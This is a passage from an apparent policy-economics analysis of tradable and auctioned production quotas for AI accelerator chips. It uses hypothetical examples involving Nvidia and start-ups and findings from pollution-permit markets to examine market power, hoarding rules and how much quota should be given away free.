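If designers could sell their quota, a start-up with a better chip but no quota could buy some and make its chip. But Nvidia could also buy up the quota that governments had reserved for start-ups. Most of the theory about such trades comes from markets in pollution permits.

### Who gains from a sale

Suppose a start-up holds 2 of the 70 units in the earlier example. At an elasticity of 2, chips sell for 119.5 per unit. The start-up spends 60 to make a unit and would earn 59.5, while Nvidia spends 30 and would earn 89.5. Both companies gain if the start-up sells its quota to Nvidia at any price per unit between those two profits. At 75, the start-up receives 150 instead of the 119 it would have earned from making the chips, and Nvidia makes 29 on the deal. If several designers with Nvidia's costs wanted the quota, they would bid the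 price up towards 89.5, and the start-up would get nearly all the gain. Chip buyers pay the same as before because the world still makes 70 units, but they have one fewer supplier.

Quota would instead move from Nvidia to the start-up if the start-up had the better chip. If customers would pay 150 for a unit that costs 40 to make, the start-up would earn 110 on it before paying for quota, and could buy more quota at, say, 100.

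In a competitive market, quota ends up with whoever can earn most from it, and the initial division only determines who gets paid. Hahn and Stavins (2012), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, call this the independence property. It is politically useful because a government can set the cap and then give quota to companies whose support it needs, without changing the total or making the cap more expensive to meet. For example, a 40 percent share ceiling might enrich Nvidia's rivals without increasing their chip output, since Nvidia could buy quota from them.

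Updating the split each year based on how many chips each designer made would weaken the independence property. A designer that sold quota this year would make fewer chips and receive a smaller share next year, so it might refuse to sell even to a company with a better product.

### How Nvidia could move the price of quota

The property also fails if one company is large enough to influence the price. Hahn (1981), in *An Assessment of the Viability of Marketable Permits*, modelled a permit market with one such company, work that led to his article *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1984). All the other companies take the price as given. The large company knows that each permit it buys raises the price of the others it is buying, so it stops early. If it has permits to sell, it holds some back to keep the price up. In either case, it trades until

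value of its last unit = quota price + (units bought × price rise from buying one more).

For a seller, the number of units bought is negative.

To apply this to accelerators, suppose that Nvidia serves its most eager customers first, so each extra unit of quota earns it less: 135 minus the number of units it already has. An extra unit earns its rivals, combined, 140 minus twice the number they have. With 70 units in all, a competitive market would give Nvidia 45 and its rivals 25, at a quota price of 90. The table compares that market with one in which Nvidia uses its influence.

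| Situation | Nvidia's initial quota | Trade in a competitive market | Trade when Nvidia influences the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% share ceiling | 35 | Buys 10 at 90 | Buys 6 at 82 |
| Quota matches what Nvidia would use | 45 | None | None |
| Rivals' chips later improve | 45 | Sells 10 at 100 | Sells 6 at 108 |

(In the last row, one more unit earns the rivals 170 minus twice the number they have.)

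Under the ceiling, Nvidia stops at 41 units, including six it buys. The last unit is worth 94 to Nvidia, which equals the price of 82 plus the 12 that one more purchase would add to the cost of those six.

A large company has no reason to influence the price if it starts with the amount it would use anyway. A historical split would give Nvidia about 46 units, so in this example it would hardly need to trade at first. But if its rivals later caught up, it would become a seller with a reason to hold quota back.

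In both cases where Nvidia influences the price, four units of quota fail to reach the company that could earn more from them, which lowers the industry's total profit by 24, or only about 0.3 percent. The effect on how that profit is divided is much larger. Under the ceiling, Nvidia's rivals receive 492 for the quota they sell instead of 900.

Hahn found a similar pattern when he simulated a market in sulphur oxide permits for Los Angeles. Under competition, the largest polluter, an electric utility, would have held between 23 and 48 percent of the permits. He then gave the utility as much influence as possible by assuming it was the only buyer. In one scenario its share fell only from 43 to 40 percent, but the permit price halved from $2,000 to $1,000. Across the scenarios, the total cost of controlling pollution rose by between zero and 10 percent.

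Google might be large enough to influence the quota price too, which makes the outcome harder to predict. Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, reviews a model in which every trader is large. In that model, buyers understate what they would pay, sellers overstate what they need, and fewer permits change hands than in a competitive market. But he suspects the model would have several possible outcomes, including the competitive one, if traders could choose their bids more freely.

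Permit markets have shown little sign of manipulation. In the US sulphur market, four companies received 43 percent of the permits for 1995 to 1999. Montero reviews two studies that found no indication that these companies manipulated the market, though he notes that neither was a formal test. By comparison, Nvidia alone would hold about 66 percent of accelerator quota under a historical split.

Letting designers save quota for later years would make a large seller more powerful. In one of Montero's examples, a company that starts with the entire stock of saved permits raises the initial price by 55 percent and total costs by 28 percent. If the company starts with no stock and has to buy, total costs rise by only 7 percent, because sellers know it will need to buy again. Designers could also use saved quota to exceed the annual cap later, so governments would probably want unused quota to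 expire.

### Buying quota to keep a rival small

Nvidia might also buy quota to weaken a competitor. *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights* (Misiolek and Elder, 1989) adds this motive to Hahn's model. A large company can raise its rivals' costs by keeping permits away from them, then profit in the market where they all sell their products. This gives a company that sells permits another reason to hold them back, and a company that buys them a reason to buy more than in Hahn's model, which could bring its purchases closer to the efficient number or well past it.

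The start-up with the better chip would earn 220 from its 2 units of quota. Nvidia would earn only 179 from them, so in a competitive market the start-up would keep them. But if the start-up's success would later cost Nvidia 100 in lost profit, Nvidia would pay up to 279 for the quota. The start-up would also count its own later profits when deciding whether to sell, but these might well be smaller than Nvidia's loss, because competition would lower prices and some of what Nvidia lost would go to customers.

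Montero doubts that this motive changes trading patterns in a predictable way. When he added a product market to Hahn's model, the large company cut its own output and so needed fewer permits. In his numerical example, this and the rivals' increased demand for permits cancelled out the effect of the exclusion motive. The danger of exclusion seems greater for accelerators, because a polluter without enough permits can often install cleaner equipment, but a chip designer without quota can't make any chips that the cap covers.

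Nvidia could leave some quota unused to raise the price of its other chips. Under a historical split, if it left one of its 45.9 units idle, it would lose about 20 at an elasticity of 1 but gain about 93 at an elasticity of 0.5. Nvidia would profit from idle quota if the elasticity were below about 0.8, which is possible over a few months, when buyers have little time to adjust.

### Rules against hoarding

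A use-or-lose rule, under which unused quota returns to the government, would discourage Nvidia from leaving quota idle. The government would have to reclaim it early enough for another designer to order memory and packaging. But the rule would not stop Nvidia from buying a rival's quota and using it for its own chips.

Limiting each designer's holdings to its historical share would stop Nvidia from buying the start-up's 2 units, but would not make Nvidia sell any of its own. When its rivals' chips improved, Nvidia would still keep 4 units that those rivals could use more profitably. A lower limit would force it to sell them, but would amount to a share ceiling.

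Governments could ban sales of reserved quota to stop established designers from buying it. In the first example, the start-up would then lose the 31 it gains by selling, and its quota would go unused if its chip failed. Allowing sales only to other newcomers would reduce this waste, because a newcomer with a successful chip could buy quota from one whose chip failed.

Under Hahn's model, a different remedy would be to give the large company exactly the quota it would use in a competitive market. Regulators rarely know enough to do that, as Montero points out, and the right amount for accelerators would change with each generation of chips. Regulators could instead withhold a little of every designer's free quota and auction it, so that some was always for sale. The US sulphur programme auctioned less than 3 percent of its permits each year, a proportion equal to about 2 of the 70 accelerator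 units.

### Selling the whole quota at auction

In the simplest auction, each designer states how many units it would buy at each price. The government holding the auction finds the price at which the bids add up to 70 units, and every winner pays that price. Chips would cost no more than if the quota were given away free, because the world would make the same number of them. But governments would collect the scarcity rent and could spend it on inspections or use it to cut taxes. They would still have to agree on which of them held each auction.

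Nvidia would lose from the cap if it had to pay much for its quota. At an elasticity of 1, if Nvidia had to buy the 45.9 units that a historical split would give it for free, it would earn less than without a cap at any quota price above 12.9 per unit. That is well below the scarcity rent of 42.9 per unit. At an elasticity of 2, it would earn less even if the quota were free.

The auction price could easily be higher than the scarcity rent. A designer that earns 112.9 on one more unit is willing to pay almost that much for the quota, including the 70 it would have earned without a cap. If all the bidders had the same costs and competed hard, the government would collect nearly all their profit. Designers with better chips would keep more, because the least profitable winner would set the price. Even so, most designers would lose their financial reason to support the cap, and many would have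 a strong reason to oppose it.

Newcomers could bid without any past output, but they would need a lot of cash. If 100 in the example stands for the $25,000 price of an H100, a quota price of 60 means $15,000 per H100-equivalent. Cerebras would need at least roughly 0.4 percent of the capped total, or about 70,000 H100-equivalents, to cover its research spending. That quota would cost over $1 billion a year, more than the company's expected revenue for 2026. Governments could help by letting winners pay after they sell their chips.

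An open auction might also attract bidders that make no chips. Environmental groups have bought pollution permits to retire them, and groups that want slower AI development could do the same with accelerator quota unless governments restricted bidding to designers.

Large designers could manipulate an auction too. Nvidia might bid for fewer units than it wants, to lower the price of those it wins. Montero shows that a large company may even do better by skipping the auction and buying permits from the winners afterwards. He had earlier proposed refunding part of each bidder's payment, so that the bidder pays only what its permits would have been worth to the other bidders.

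In the trading example with a quota price of 90, Nvidia would win 45 units and pay 4,050. Those units would have been worth 2,025 to its rivals, so Nvidia would get a refund of half its payment. Nvidia could not then gain by bidding dishonestly, but governments would have to explain why it received the largest refund. In Montero's example of five plants discharging waste into Chile's Bio-Bio River, the refunds range from $38 to $577,913.

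### How much quota would have to be free?

Governments could give away enough quota to protect designers' profits and auction the rest. *Neutralizing the Adverse Industry Impacts of CO2 Abatement Policies* (Bovenberg and Goulder, 2001) studied a similar question with a model of the US economy. It found that refunding all of a carbon tax to the producers who paid it would leave them substantially better off than with no tax, because they could pass most of the burden on to consumers. The government could therefore protect their profits while keeping part of the revenue, at little extra cost to the economy. Giving away all carbon permits would likewise more than protect their profits.

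Accelerator designers would probably pass on less of the cost. At an elasticity of 1, they might pay 112.9 for a unit of quota, while the cap raises the chip price by 42.9, which covers 38 percent of that cost. At an elasticity of 2, the price rise covers only 22 percent. The rest would come out of their existing high profits, so they would need much more free quota.

The amount is easiest to calculate if the auction price equals a designer's profit per unit before it pays for quota. Any quota it bought would then add nothing to its profit, so its free quota alone would have to equal its break-even share. The table gives that amount in units for Nvidia and for all five large designers, assuming they each have a unit cost of 30 and would keep their present shares if there were no cap.

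| Price elasticity | Profit per unit under the cap | Free units Nvidia needs | Free units all five need | Units left to auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 174.1 | 26.3 | 40.2 | 29.8 |
| 1 | 112.9 | 40.6 | 62.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 89.5 | 51.2 | 78.2 | None |

At an elasticity of 1, governments could auction 8 of the 70 units, about 11 percent, without reducing any designer's profit. Newcomers could bid for them, and the auction would raise about 900. At an elasticity of 2, even giving the designers all 70 units for free would leave them worse off as a group. Governments could still protect Nvidia by giving it 51.2 units, but its rivals would then get fewer than under a historical split.

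Protecting AMD would take few free units, but governments would have to base the number on a generous forecast of AMD's output. If AMD expected to make 10 units without a cap, it would need 5.6 free units at an elasticity of 1, as in the earlier example. But if Nvidia also expected to keep its 65.5 units and the other three expected no change, the five designers' forecasts would add up to almost 105 units. Every designer would have a reason to exaggerate its expected growth, so governments would need their own forecast.

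Regulators would also have to choose how much quota to give away free before they knew how buyers would respond to the cap. Instead of promising Nvidia a number of units, they could promise it quota worth 4,585 at the auction price. That would be 40.6 units at a price of 112.9 and only 26.3 at 174.1. Nvidia would then have another reason to bid low, since a lower auction price would give it more free quota. Regulators could reduce that problem by using only its rivals' bids to calculate Nvidia's free quota.
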